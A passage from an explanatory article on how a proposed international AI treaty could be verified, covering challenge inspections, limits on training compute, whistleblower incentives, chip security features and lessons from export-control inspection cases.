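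The owner may also get more warning than the deadline alone would give. The draft lets a country raise a concern first, and the accused country then has five days to explain itself. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. Each would therefore hear about an inspection on its own territory before the deadline period began, and could veto it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, prevents such vetoes by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

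Inspectors would usually be too late to interrupt a training run that barely exceeded the limit. The draft would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By the draft's estimate, 100,000 H100 chips could reach that limit in under three hours, and 1,000 could reach it in about 12 days. A run a thousand times larger would take the 100,000 chips nearly four months, long enough for a tip to lead to an inspection before the run ended.

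The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If analysts wrongly flagged 50 ordinary data centers there, as in the example of 1,000 sites, inspectors would need two and a half years to clear them all. For most suspicions, they would need better evidence than a satellite image before using an inspection, which is another reason tips from insiders matter.

### What governments have tried

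Neither set of proposals is in force, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. But many of the proposed measures have been used elsewhere. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. IAEA inspectors can interview the operators of nuclear plants, and the agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no country requested one in the first 25 years after it took effect in 1997.

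Other ideas have not been tried. The RAND working paper proposes that AI companies regularly send staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control, so that a government could not block or identify informants. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody outside would know who had talked. Staff at a completely secret site would not be on the list of visitors, but a colleague who noticed their absence might be.

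The technical tools are at an early stage. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in which security features built into chips helped keep an AI safety test confidential. A determined government could probably hack these features, and they are designed to check declared computing, not to find hidden buildings.

The closest thing to a trial of data center inspections comes from export controls, and the results are not encouraging. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed an American inspector fake equipment. In the DeepSeek case, the servers were reportedly real, but dealers dismantled them after the servers had passed inspection, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Inspectors could expose dummy servers by switching them on and checking their serial numbers, but a single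 visit cannot stop someone from removing real ones later. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and leave cameras behind to make sure none are removed. They think governments could start doing this immediately if the host country lets inspectors in.
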